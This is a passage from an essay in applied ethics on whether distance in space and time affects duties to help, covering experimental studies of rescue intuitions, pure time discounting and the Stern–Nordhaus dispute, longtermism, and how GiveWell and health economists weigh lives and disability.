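The shorter paper also reports two new experiments on Kamm's suggestion about the location of the helper's means. In the first, 183 British participants read about two men, Dave and John, on opposite sides of a canal in which someone was drowning. Each man could run to the water and hold out a stick. The stick lay either at the water's edge or beside the man, who then had to carry it. A stick at the edge was either sturdy or brittle, and one beside the man was either light or very heavy, so each stick was either likely or unlikely to work. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each man should risk his life to attempt the rescue.

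Nagel and Waldmann had every participant judge two men, which let them study two kinds of judgement in one experiment. In *joint evaluation*, a person compares cases side by side and pays attention to whatever differs between them. In *separate evaluation*, different people judge different versions, so a factor can influence them without their noticing. This matters for distance because someone who says distance doesn't count might still feel less moved by a distant case seen alone.

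When participants evaluated the cases jointly, the location of the stick made no significant difference (p = 0.36), though they tended slightly to expect more of the man whose stick was further from the water. The chance of success did matter, with a fairly substantial effect of 0.64 standard deviations. When the two factors conflicted, participants thought a man with a distant but usable stick had a stronger duty than a man with a brittle one at the water's edge.

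When participants evaluated the cases separately, neither distance nor the chance of success had a measurable effect. This is limited evidence that distance does not matter. Almost everyone thinks the chance of success matters, so a comparison that missed its effect could also have missed an effect of distance. Each group had only about thirty people, too few to reliably detect anything but a large difference. Nagel and Waldmann suggest that participants with nothing to compare simply registered that each man could do something to help.

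In the second experiment, 212 British participants judged whether two British men should each transfer £10 by online banking to save Haitian children from a deadly disease. The money was in a bank in either Haiti or Britain, and the help was equally effective in every version. The men also differed in whether they had personally chosen to keep their money with the Bank of Haiti or used an international bank whose staff moved it to wherever it earned most. Neither man had ever been to Haiti. Nagel and Waldmann concluded from the two experiments that having one's means near the victim increases people's sense of obligation only when it indicates a better chance of helping or more personal involvement.

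A later, simpler study again shows how easily distance gets mixed up with other factors. *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 3)* (Bauer, 2025) describes an online survey of 630 people by two master's students, Bastian Göbbels and Marina Hinkel. Each participant read about one child with a life-threatening kidney problem who lived in the participant's neighbourhood, the same federal state or a distant country in the Global South. The child needed either one of the participant's kidneys or a third of the participant's monthly income for two years.

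People were as willing to help a child elsewhere in their state as one in their neighbourhood, but less willing to help a child in a far-away country. If distance alone reduced willingness, one might expect some decline within the state too. The drop at the national border could reflect nationality, doubts about how well the money would work abroad, or distance itself, and the design can't separate them. The students analysed only whether people *would* donate, not their answers about whether someone in that position *should*, so the result shows more about willingness than about judgements of duty.

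### Harming people nearby

Two recent pieces of research found that closeness affects moral choices, but they concern willingness to harm someone rather than to help. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports two studies by Federica Alfeo, Antonietta Curci and Tiziana Lanciano that used computer-based versions of the footbridge dilemma, in which killing one person would save five. In the first, 261 people had to decide whether to push the victim, shoot him or pull a lever that opened a trapdoor, and they were less willing to kill when the method brought them closer to him. In the second, with 46 people, the method was always a lever and only the visible distance to the victim changed. Participants were again less willing to sacrifice him when he was close. *Up Close & Personal* (2022), a preprint on similar dilemmas, also found that participants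 considered killing one to save many less acceptable when the scenario felt close.

These results fit with Nagel and Waldmann's. People may find it harder to kill someone within reach and still believe they have an equal duty to save a drowning child at any distance. The studies also varied the distance to the potential victim, but not to the five people the killing would save. They do suggest one way nearness could influence people who don't believe it matters. Participants reported stronger guilt, shame and regret when the victim was close, and tended to choose the option they expected to distress them least. If something similar happens with rescue, it would support Unger's suspicion that we respond to how a need strikes us rather than to its moral importance.

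### From intuitions to duties

Nagel and Waldmann measured what people think, and people can be wrong. In *Outsiders*, Singer lists moral outlooks that seemed obvious to those who held them, including the belief that white people owe more to other white people, and concludes that an intuition's popularity is no evidence that it is justified. By that standard, he can't treat Nagel and Waldmann's null result as proof that he is right about distance.

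The result still weakens the case against him, because Kamm's argument that nearness matters relies on a reaction to matched cases. If most people don't have that reaction once the factors that usually accompany distance are removed, she has to explain why readers should trust hers over theirs. Her principle of contextual interaction lets her reply that the experiments covered only a handful of settings, and distance might still matter in one that nobody tested. But a claim that can be defended this way against every null result also gains little support from the ordinary feeling that charity begins at home, since certainty, vividness and membership can account for much of that feeling.

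The experiments asked what helpers *should* do, not how much we should blame them for doing nothing. Hartford thinks distance belongs to the question of blame. On the account she adopts, blame depends on how much concern for others a person's conduct reveals. Someone who watches a child drown shows a gross indifference that someone who deletes a charity's email need not show, even if both acts are equally wrong. How much we blame someone often doesn't match how wrong the act was. A cult member whose leaders manipulated him into poisoning his own children does something terrible, yet we may blame him less because they deceived him.

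Hartford uses the distinction between wrongness and blame to answer a self-serving argument by rich people in poor countries, that if distance makes no difference, then ignoring the poverty around them is no worse than ignoring it from abroad. Their neglect may be no more wrong, but they may still deserve more blame for it. Even so, distance itself may explain little of the difference in blame. Someone who watched the same child drown on a live video link, knowing that one click would save her, and closed the window to go on shopping would seem about as callous as the man who leaves her to drown in the pond.

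What Hartford calls the callousness objection is a harder case for Singer and Unger. Suppose a man sees a child drowning in a pond, and wading in would ruin a watch that he would otherwise sell to save two children overseas. If distance makes no difference and numbers count, he should apparently keep the watch dry and let the child in front of him drown. Nearly everyone would be appalled if he did. Kamm's supporters can say that this is because the child in the pond has a stronger claim on him. Hartford's distinction allows a different explanation, that we are judging the character of someone who could stand there and do the sum. Under either explanation, the example is uncomfortable for anyone who holds that only the number of lives matters, since on that view the man did the right thing.

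## Do future lives count as much as present ones?

The location claim applies to time as well as distance, so a child whom Maya's medicine could cure in eighty years matters as much as one it could cure today. Many economists who advise governments assume otherwise. When they compare the cost of a sea wall or a carbon tax with its benefits decades later, they often use a formula that gives wellbeing less weight the later it comes.

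### The Ramsey rule

The formula goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who asked in 1928 how much a nation ought to save. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, derives it by supposing that a society wants the greatest total of wellbeing over time, possibly with less weight on later wellbeing. Suppose a small project takes some consumption from people today and gives more to people later. It improves matters only if its yearly rate of return is higher than

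r = δ + ηg

Economists call r the discount rate. Its second part, ηg, accounts for later people being richer. The growth rate g is how fast average consumption rises each year, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people a century from now will consume about seven times as much as we do. An extra pound would then add about a seventh as much to their wellbeing as to ours if η is 1, and about a fiftieth as much if η is 2.

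One way to choose η is to imagine carrying money in a leaky bucket from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000. A person who would accept a loss of up to 60 per cent has an η of 1, and one who would accept up to 80 per cent has an η of more than 1.7. Neither η nor g makes a future person matter less, since the same reasoning favours giving a pound to a poor person over a rich one today. If climate change left later generations poorer than us, g would be negative and ηg would give their gains more weight than ours.

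The remaining term, δ (delta), is the rate of pure time preference, the only term that discounts wellbeing itself. If two people have the same headache, one this year and one in 2526, a δ above zero makes curing the later headache count for less merely because of its date. A unit of wellbeing t years from now gets the weight 1/(1 + δ)^t, so even a small δ makes a large difference over long periods. The table shows how many future lives count as much as one present life.

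| δ per year | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 | 21,000 |
| 1.5% | 4.4 | 1,710 | 2.9 million |

### The chance that nobody will be there

The lowest of these rates, 0.1 per cent, comes from Nicholas Stern, the economist who led a review of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern thought that a benefit should not count for less just because it comes later. His rate is an estimate of the chance that something other than climate change wipes out humanity in any given year. At that rate, people have about a 61 per cent chance of still being around in 500 years, so a benefit due then is worth about 61 per cent of a certain one. An impartial person would discount an uncertain benefit to a neighbour tomorrow for the same reason.

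If we knew for certain that people would be alive in 2526, Stern's reason for discounting their wellbeing would disappear, but someone with a pure time preference would still discount it. Higher rates are hard to explain as allowances for extinction, because a 1 per cent annual risk would give humanity less than one chance in a hundred of lasting five centuries. Philosophers who think that δ should be zero object only to pure time preference, so they can consistently accept Stern's 0.1 per cent.

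### Why lateness might not matter at all

Sidgwick held that a good is worth no less because it comes later. Ramsey agreed, although the Ramsey rule includes δ, a rate of pure time preference, which discounts well-being only because it is in the future. Lloyd (2021) notes in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* that Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. John Rawls, the best-known twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference, so the view is not limited to utilitarians.

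Most of these writers treat the point as close to self-evident, which won't persuade anyone who doesn't find it so. Greaves adds an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. By the Pareto principle, an outcome is better if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. Then it is better that she lives later, but a positive δ can rank that outcome as worse.

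A positive δ also causes a problem with the past. If the same rate applied throughout history, then at 1.5 per cent a death in 1526 was 1,710 times as bad as a death today, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, judgements shift as time passes. Greaves gives the example of Ben, who discounts his own future pleasure by an extreme 60 per cent a day but doesn't discount the past. On Monday he can choose one doughnut on Tuesday, which he values at 0.4, or two on Wednesday, which he values at 0.32, so he picks the one. By Wednesday he values the two days' doughnuts equally and regrets his choice, as he could have foreseen on Monday.

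When people choose to have good things sooner within their own lives, any loss falls only on them. *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that anyone who thinks we should satisfy people's preferences has some reason to respect this wish, however hard it is to defend. That reason disappears when one generation gains and another loses, because the impatient people are no longer the ones who lose.

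Some economists worry that a zero rate would demand too much. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, the present generation would have to save at least two-thirds of its income for people who would be richer than it is. Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit had already pointed out that this kind of argument is an objection to the maximising claim, not to the equal worth of later wellbeing. Arrow's figure also depends on η, because a higher η means there is less reason to save for people richer than ourselves.

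### Stern against Nordhaus

Stern's review set off a dispute with the American economist William Nordhaus, who had built one of the main models of climate economics. In Greaves's comparison, Stern has δ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and growth at 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus has δ at 1 per cent, η at 2 and growth at 2 per cent, which gives 5 per cent, though other accounts put his δ at 1.5 per cent. Preventing £1 million of climate damage a century from now is worth about £249,000 today at Stern's rate and about £7,600 at Nordhaus's. Stern therefore favoured large, immediate cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favoured a much more gradual tightening.

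δ, which reflects how much future people matter relative to present ones, accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ and changed nothing else, his rate would have been 4.1 per cent and the £1 million would have been worth about £18,000. Most of the gap comes from their different views about growth and about how much less a pound benefits richer people. Over many centuries δ matters more, because it applies every year whether or not growth continues.

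Nordhaus objected mainly to Stern's method. He thought economists should base the discount rate on the returns investors earn, which he put at around 6 per cent, and he accused Stern's team of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire" by imposing its own ethics on the world. Market returns matter when the choice is between two investments. If vaccines return 6 per cent and emission cuts return 2, future people may be better off if we fund the vaccines. But if the alternative to cutting emissions is spending the money on ourselves, the Ramsey rule is the right test.

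Interest rates also reflect only the choices of people alive today. The economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government should represent only the preferences of its present members. Arthur Pigou, an earlier economist, thought the state was also a trustee for the unborn. On his view, the behaviour of today's savers can't settle what a government owes to future generations.

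### Owing more to our children's generation

The political philosopher Simon Caney argues that when a person lives doesn't make her less deserving or her needs less pressing, so it can't lower her moral status. Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, points out that this isn't enough to show that δ, the rate of pure time preference, should be zero. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower moral status. His reasons are agent-relative, and he asks whether a whole generation could have such reasons to favour the generations closest to it.

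*Discounting for kinship* means giving later generations less weight because our family ties to them are weaker. On this view, the next generation consists of our children, or our nephews and nieces, and common-sense morality allows or even requires us to favour them. We may also favour our grandchildren, though less strongly, and so on down the line.

Parfit had discussed this idea in about a page and concluded that it could not justify the discount rates economists use. He held that special ties make no difference to the wrongness of inflicting grave harm, so our distant kinship with people born in 500 years couldn't excuse us for poisoning their water. Mogensen finds that hard to believe, because many people who would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and on to one would have much stronger reasons not to if the one were their own child. He adds that a large enough policy changes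 who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries everyone alive may owe their existence to it. On some accounts, those people can't complain that the policy harmed them.

Parfit also objected to a constant δ. He argued that a family tie adds to the concern we owe everyone. As the tie weakens, the extra concern shrinks towards nothing but the basic concern remains, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger living now. Mogensen agrees, and accepts that δ must therefore decline over time. Economists usually avoid declining rates because they lead to foreseeable reversals, in which one government adopts a plan knowing that a later one will want to drop it. Mogensen thinks such a reversal may be a fault in a single person, but a society consists of different people at different times, with different children to care about, so its reversals are no more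 inconsistent than a disagreement between two people.

Even so, kinship supports much less discounting than many economists apply. Someone who applied a δ of 1.5 per cent to descendants 500 years away would have to value one living relative as much as 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. Kinship also covers only our own descendants. To most people in rich countries, someone in Bangladesh in 2126 is no more of a stranger than someone in Bangladesh today. In choosing between cutting emissions and paying for clinics there now, they have no reason based on kinship to prefer the earlier beneficiaries. And because different people have different descendants, kinship gives governments no single δ to use in their formulas.

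Mogensen suggests that these last two difficulties disappear when humanity acts together. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two mothers can save only two of them, and only by cooperating. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save their own two children. In the same way, present humanity as a whole might have reason to put the next generation first, since nobody in it will be a stranger to all of us. Mogensen admits he hasn't worked out who exactly this "we" is, or whether individuals must act on its reasons.

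The worry about clan loyalty remains even if humanity acts together, because we can still ask how much weight we would give to human beings discovered on another planet. Mogensen suggests that, leaving extinction risk aside, the weight on later generations should never fall below about 1/500. He also thinks morality permits most of this discounting but doesn't require it.

Discounting for kinship therefore does not refute the location claim. If Maya's daughter needed the medicine in eighty years, kinship would give Maya no reason to discount her daughter's wellbeing.

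### The bunker

Lloyd rejects the location claim, at least for time. He defends *Robust Temporalism*, the view that mere nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. His main example is a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days. The other will destroy a town in seventy years, when 6,000 people will live there. She can disarm only one. Many people have told Lloyd that she should save the 5,000.

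Critics of discounting often cite a 2003 survey by the psychologist Shane Frederick, in which 64 per cent of respondents judged a death from pollution in a hundred years as bad as one next year. Lloyd replies that people can think two deaths equally bad and still feel a more urgent responsibility to prevent one of them. Respondents did seem to discount when asked how many lives a programme would have to save a century from now to match 100 lives saved this year. Their median answer was 324, which implies a δ of about 1.2 per cent.

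Frederick suspected that some respondents doubted whether distant benefits would arrive, and others may have taken the question as a hint that future lives should count for less. The bunker example raises a similar doubt, because seventy years leaves plenty of time for someone to evacuate the town, and readers may allow for that even though the example excludes it.

Lloyd explains the reaction by treating nearness in time as a kind of relationship. At any moment, a person can still influence a certain range of future events. The woman in the bunker and someone in the first town next week have almost the same range, while a person living seventy years later can no longer affect anything that happens before then. Lloyd thinks that people who face the same open future share a moral burden, and that this might create special obligations, as friendship does. On his account, distance in space makes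 no difference to the duty to save, so he can discount for time without accepting Kamm's view about nearness.

The relationship is thin, since everyone now alive has it with everyone else, including enemies. Lloyd concedes that he can't yet define how far two people's ranges overlap. The relationship also holds only between beings who can have duties. Babies can't, so the babies in the first town presumably get none of the extra protection their parents get. Lloyd accepts that his argument fits best with a hierarchy in which beings capable of moral choice have stronger claims than others.

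Like Mogensen, Lloyd rejects a constant δ. At 1.5 per cent a year, one life today would outweigh a billion lives about 1,400 years from now, and he thinks no delay could justify that. His discount function falls with time but levels off above zero, because he thinks we owe something to everyone, whenever they live. Giving up a constant rate brings back the problem of reversals. He defends them with the example of a man who is setting up a charitable foundation to support a museum of his archaeologist wife's finds. An oracle has told the man that she will die and that he will marry a cancer researcher, whose work he will then have more reason to support. He may have good reason now to write a charter that his later self can't change.

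### From zero discounting to strong longtermism

If the rate of pure time preference, δ, is zero, waiting often does more good than acting now. Suppose a health service can buy an expensive patented drug now, or wait ten years until the patent expires and save more lives with the same money. The philosopher James Wilson calculated that pure time preference would typically justify buying now only if the rate were at least 3 per cent a year. At that rate, a benefit in a century would be worth about a twentieth of the same benefit today. Someone who rejects pure time preference needs another reason to treat the patients who are already ill.

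The number of people who may live after us has much larger consequences. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill set these out in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), and Lloyd quotes their main figures. If the population stays at about 10 billion people a century, and there is a 1 per cent chance that civilisation lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, the expected number of future people is a quadrillion (10^15), or about 100,000 for every person alive today. If people settled 0.01 per cent of the solar systems in the Milky Way for a billion years, there would be 10^24 future people.

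Greaves and MacAskill then compare costs. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, saves a life for about $3,500. By one estimate, reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology costs between $0.10 and $100 per expected year of life. At the bottom of that range, a life of seventy years costs $7, so $3,500 buys 500 future lives in expectation. Spent on asteroid defence, at an estimated $2.50 per year of life, the same sum buys 20. They conclude that a donor's best options are those with the best effects on the far future, and that when so much is at stake, donors generally ought to choose one of them.

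The comparison is less certain than the number of possible future lives suggests. At the top of the cost range for biotechnology, saving a future life costs $7,000, so the same $3,500 saves only half a life. The malaria charity then saves more lives per dollar, even if future lives count fully.

### People who may never exist

If humanity dies out before the 500 people in the comparison would have been born, they will never exist, and it is hard to see who has lost anything. Lloyd grants for the sake of argument that bringing 500 people into good lives matters as much as saving 500 from death, but many people would deny it. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we should favour making people happy and be "neutral about making happy people".

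The view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone is most plausible when our choices affect whether there will be any people at all. It is much less plausible when people will certainly exist and our choices affect how well they live. Suppose a government buries toxic waste that will leak in 300 years. The policy may also change which couples meet, so that the victims would not have existed without it and are no worse off because of it. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Few people conclude that the leak doesn't matter. The more natural lesson is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person, in which case people whose existence depends on our choices still count.

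Extinction is a harder case because nobody would be left to suffer from it. Someone who is neutral about creating new lives can see it as a catastrophe for the eight billion people it kills without also counting the quadrillion future lives that would never happen. But the philosopher John Broome has argued that this neutrality is difficult to state consistently. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or a different child with an excellent life. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then having the first child must be as good as having the second, but the second is plainly better. A defender of neutrality can reply that having a child and having none are incomparable rather than equally good. Most people also think it wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but misery, and it is odd for a possible child's misery to count against creating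 her if her happiness would count for nothing.

Neutrality has drawbacks, but many people will think it worth accepting anyway. If they are right, they can reject the longtermist case for preventing extinction. They would still have reason to prevent, for example, a tyranny that might last for centuries, because it would affect whoever lives under it.

### Tiny chances of vast totals

Greaves and MacAskill point out that a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^24 future people has the same expected value as a quadrillion people for certain. If chances and totals can offset each other like this, a large enough total can outweigh any certain benefit, however small the chance of reaching it. Suppose a donor could either save 1,000 people for certain or fund a scheme with one chance in 10^18 of making room for 10^24 people, which is an expected million lives. By that measure she should fund the scheme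 and let the 1,000 die, though the scheme will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this implication *fanaticism*.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is to avoid this problem by ignoring chances below some threshold without reaching absurd conclusions. A 99.9 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people seems better than saving 1,000 for certain. If we keep multiplying the number of people by ten, each time cutting the chance by 0.1 per cent of its current value, every step looks like an improvement, but after 10,000 steps the chance of saving anyone is only about 1 in 22,000. A person who prefers the certain rescue to this final gamble must either refuse one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

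People also often act sensibly on small chances. Safety inspectors at nuclear plants, for example, do worthwhile work even though any one of them will probably never prevent a meltdown. If a quadrillion lives are at stake, saving an expected 500 lives means that a donor's money has one chance in two trillion of making the difference. But many donors together might lower the risk by more than a tiny amount, just as many voters together decide an election. The objection is most convincing against the figure for settling the galaxy, because that outcome is itself unlikely. It is weaker against reducing a substantial risk by methods that we know work.

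### What we cannot foresee

Our ignorance of the long run is harder to dismiss. Most of an action's remote effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation, but others don't cancel so easily. Saving children from malaria may lower birth rates, raise incomes or put pressure on a fragile state, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether the long-run effects are good, with no obvious way to weigh them. Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that someone who cares about all these effects may be unable to rank a malaria charity above one that grants the wishes of sick children in rich countries.

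Longtermists can reply that this is a reason to aim for effects that will certainly last, and preventing extinction is the clearest example. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that many such opportunities exist. In *The Scope of Longtermism* (2021), he argues that most effects fade with time or get lost among other influences. His argument could still allow for a few exceptional projects, but a donor would have to know whether they would do good or harm. Research on dangerous viruses, for example, might speed up a vaccine or lead to an accidental release.

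We also don't know how dangerous later centuries will be, and Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) shows how much depends on this. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to last about five centuries. Cutting this century's risk to 18 per cent raises the chance of getting those five centuries by 2 percentage points, which is worth a tenth of a century of human life. If the risk is 1 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to last about a hundred centuries, and cutting this century's risk to 0.9 per cent is also worth a tenth of a century.

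With 10 billion people a century, a tenth of a century amounts to a billion lives, so the reduction in risk is still well worth having. The same 2 per cent reduction would be worth 20 trillion lives if a quadrillion were at stake, but to get near that figure, longtermists have to assume that the danger is unusually high now and will later fall almost to nothing.

They needn't be confident that it will, because the most hopeful possibility contributes most to the average. As Greaves explains, the economist Martin Weitzman noticed a similar effect in discounting. If we are unsure which constant rate is correct and average the resulting weights, the effective rate falls over time towards the lowest candidate. In the same way, a 1 per cent credence in a very safe future is enough to yield an enormous expected population. The case for strong longtermism then depends on how seriously we should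 take a 1 per cent credence about the next billion years, given how little evidence we have for it.

### Where concern for the living changes the answer

A constant δ would block the longtermist argument. At 1.5 per cent, with a steady population, the entire future would count for no more than about 67 years' worth of present lives, however long it lasts. But Mogensen and Lloyd both reject a constant δ.

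A weight that levels off weakens the argument without defeating it. If each distant person counts for 1/500 of a present one, a quadrillion of them still count for as much as two trillion present people, or about 250 times the number alive today. But the discount can change which charity does the most good. At the lowest cost estimate, $3,500 spent on biosecurity leads to 500 future lives, which at a weight of 1/500 count for as much as the one life the same money would save through bed nets. Mogensen suggests 1/500 as the minimum weight. Lloyd thinks the right weight might well be lower, in which case bed nets do more good. Bed nets also do more good than asteroid defence at any weight below 1/20.

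Concern for family doesn't change that choice. It may entitle Maya to keep paying for her daughter's music lessons, however many people might live in the future. But once she has set money aside for strangers, the children who would sleep under the nets are no more related to her than people in the distant future, a few of whom may even be her descendants. If she wants to choose the nets because of who would benefit, she has to think, as Lloyd does, that people near her in time have a stronger claim on her, or that people who may never exist have a weaker claim or none.

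## Counting and adding lives as equal units

To choose bed nets over every other use of the money she has set aside for strangers, Maya needs a way to compare benefits as different as a higher income, a straightened foot and a child's survival. She must also believe that benefits to separate people can be added together. Effective altruists both compare and add benefits when they quote the cost of saving a life, but someone can accept that benefits are comparable without accepting that they add up across people.

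### Why equal weight sends money abroad

An extra dollar matters less to richer people, and η in the Ramsey rule measures how quickly its value falls as income rises. Economists often take η to be 1, which means that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount. A person with yearly income y then has wellbeing k ln y, where k is a constant, and one more dollar adds about k/y. That is k/700 for someone on $700 a year and k/70,000 for someone on $70,000, so the dollar does about 100 times as much good for the poorer person.

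This reasoning gives equal weight to equal gains in wellbeing, with no special priority for the poor, but the same dollar produces a larger gain for a poorer person. Lower prices in poor countries don't change the figure. If everything costs half as much where the poorer person lives, she lives like someone on $1,400, but each dollar she receives buys twice as much, so the two effects cancel.

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers compared surveys from many countries in 2013 and found that life satisfaction rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling of income, in rich and poor countries alike. Because the surveys mostly compare different people, they are weaker evidence of how a gift affects one person. The true η may also be higher or lower than 1. The ratio is 100 to the power η, which is 10 if η is 0.5 and 1,000 if η is 1.5. Any of these values favors giving the money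 abroad. The exact value matters more when the alternative to cash is a vaccine.

### A unit for health

For illness and death, health economists often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which Christopher Murray, Alan Lopez and their colleagues developed in the early 1990s. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life. It has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived in ill health × disability weight

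The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose a man is born with clubfoot, which twists the foot inwards, and dies at 50 without ever being treated. At a weight of 0.237, he loses about 12 healthy years by living with the condition for 50 years. If a reference table gives people of 50 another 38 years, he loses 38 more by dying early, for a total of about 50 DALYs.

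The Global Burden of Disease study uses one reference table of life expectancy for all countries. A death at 50 in Chad therefore counts as much as a death at 50 in Japan, although the person in Chad probably had fewer years left to live. The original disability-adjusted life year (DALY) was less egalitarian in other ways. It gave a year of a young adult's life more weight than a year of an infant's or an old person's, and discounted future years at 3 per cent. The 2010 study dropped both adjustments.

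### GiveWell's prices and weights

To rank charities, GiveWell has to compare health with income. Its unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for one year. As of July 2025, it assigned the following values, which it calls moral weights, to different outcomes (GiveWell, 2025).

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing the loss of one healthy year to disability | 2.3 |
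| Preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Preventing the death of a child aged one to four | 127 |
| Preventing the death of a child aged five to nine | 134 |
| Preventing the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Preventing the death of someone over 80 | 12 |

According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, its grants between 2022 and 2024 saved lives at an average cost of about $3,500 each through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through malaria medicine, $4,500 through payments that encourage parents to have babies vaccinated, and $5,500 through the Against Malaria Foundation's nets. Greaves and MacAskill used $3,500 for the nets in 2019. A net costs only about $6, but saving a life costs about 900 times as much, mainly because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it.

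With these figures Maya can rank three uses of $5,500. Giving it to a friend who earns $70,000 raises his consumption by about 8 per cent for a year, which is worth 0.11 units. Splitting it among eight people who live on about $700 a year roughly doubles their consumption, which is worth about 8 units. Spending it on nets saves one young child, which is worth 127 units. This comparison leaves out the cost of delivering the cash, whatever the recipients invest, and the illness that the nets prevent. Still, the cash would rank above the nets only if she valued a child's life at fewer than eight doubled incomes.

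A donor's money may save fewer lives per dollar than a charity's average suggests. GiveWell (2021) gives the example of a charity that can spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, saving 200 lives at $5,000 each, and another $2 million in safer areas, saving 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million has been raised pays $8,000. This difference matters more as the sums grow. GiveWell (2026) reports that in the year to January 2026 it directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save 86,000 lives. On 30 November 2026 the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, accepts that each further dollar achieves less as funding grows,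 though he expects good opportunities to remain after this money is spent.

"A life saved" is also an ambiguous unit, because the same child can be saved more than once. Suppose a programme gives malaria medicine to a million children every year and prevents 2,500 deaths each time. Over five years it saves 12,500 lives, provided that different children would have died each year. The worst case in GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* is that the programme saves the same 2,500 frail children every year, which makes the true total 80 per cent lower.

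### Equal lives or equal years

Suppose a donor can spend $6,000 to save either one child with 60 years left to live or two adults with 20 years left each. If all lives count equally, the donor should save the adults. If all years of life count equally, the donor should save the child, who would gain 60 years compared with the adults' combined 40. Neither method depends on a person's race, country or relation to the donor, so both fit the slogan that everyone counts for one.

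The argument for counting years is that death takes the rest of a person's life, and the child loses three times as much of it as the sixty-year-old. But each would lose all the life they have left, and many people would hesitate to tell a sixty-year-old that his claim to rescue is a third of a child's. GiveWell values a five-year-old's life at about 1.6 times a forty-year-old's, which falls between counting lives and counting years. Yet it values a newborn's life below both, although the newborn has the most years ahead, and no simple count of lives or years gives that result.

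GiveWell's weights for deaths at different ages have changed a good deal. In early 2019, they came mainly from its own staff, and preventing a child's death was worth 48 units and an adult's 85. Some staff had considered how personhood develops over time, or how much grief a death causes at different ages. In most other analyses, preventing a child's death was worth one to two times as much as preventing an adult's, as GiveWell (2017) had noted. GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey poor people in Ghana and Kenya, who valued young children's lives much more highly than adults'. It moved both weights to 100, and later adjusted them by age after surveying about 70 of its largest donors. GiveWell describes the result as a collection of ad hoc projects without a clear rationale, and says it is not satisfied with it.

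Another option is to measure how people feel about their lives. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposes the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is one point on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year. A woman's recovery from depression can then count for more than it would in DALYs. But valuing a death in WELLBYs requires choosing the level of satisfaction at which life is no better than not living. If that level is 0, a child who would have lived 60 more years at a level of 5 loses 300 WELLBYs by dying, but if it is 2, she loses 180. In 2023 GiveWell tried the method on StrongMinds, a charity that provides psychotherapy, and still found it less cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities.

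### Do health units devalue disabled people?

In 1987 the philosopher John Harris argued that quality-adjusted life years put disabled people in double jeopardy. Suppose two women of thirty need the same emergency operation, each would live another 40 years, and one of them uses a wheelchair. If a year in a wheelchair counts as 0.7 of a healthy year, saving her adds 28 healthy years and saving the other woman adds 40. A hospital that wanted to add the most healthy years would always operate on the other woman first, so the disabled woman would be disadvantaged by her disability and then again by the hospital's way of choosing patients.

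The weights may also be biased. People who live with a condition often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect, so weights based on outsiders' guesses exaggerate how much the condition worsens life. In 1992 the American government rejected Oregon's plan to ration public health insurance by ranking treatments, partly because it thought the ranking relied on surveys that undervalued disabled people's lives.

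Using DALYs doesn't commit anyone to treating the other woman first. In the standard calculation, a death at thirty counts as the same number of years lost whether or not the person was disabled, and GiveWell's weights for preventing a death vary only with age. The discrimination comes from subtracting the future disability from the years saved. But disability weights are hard to abandon altogether, because if a year with clubfoot were as good as a year without it, nobody would have a reason to pay for the treatment. Singer and three colleagues replied to Harris in 1995 that self-interested people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would choose the rule that gave them the most healthy life overall, even in emergencies.

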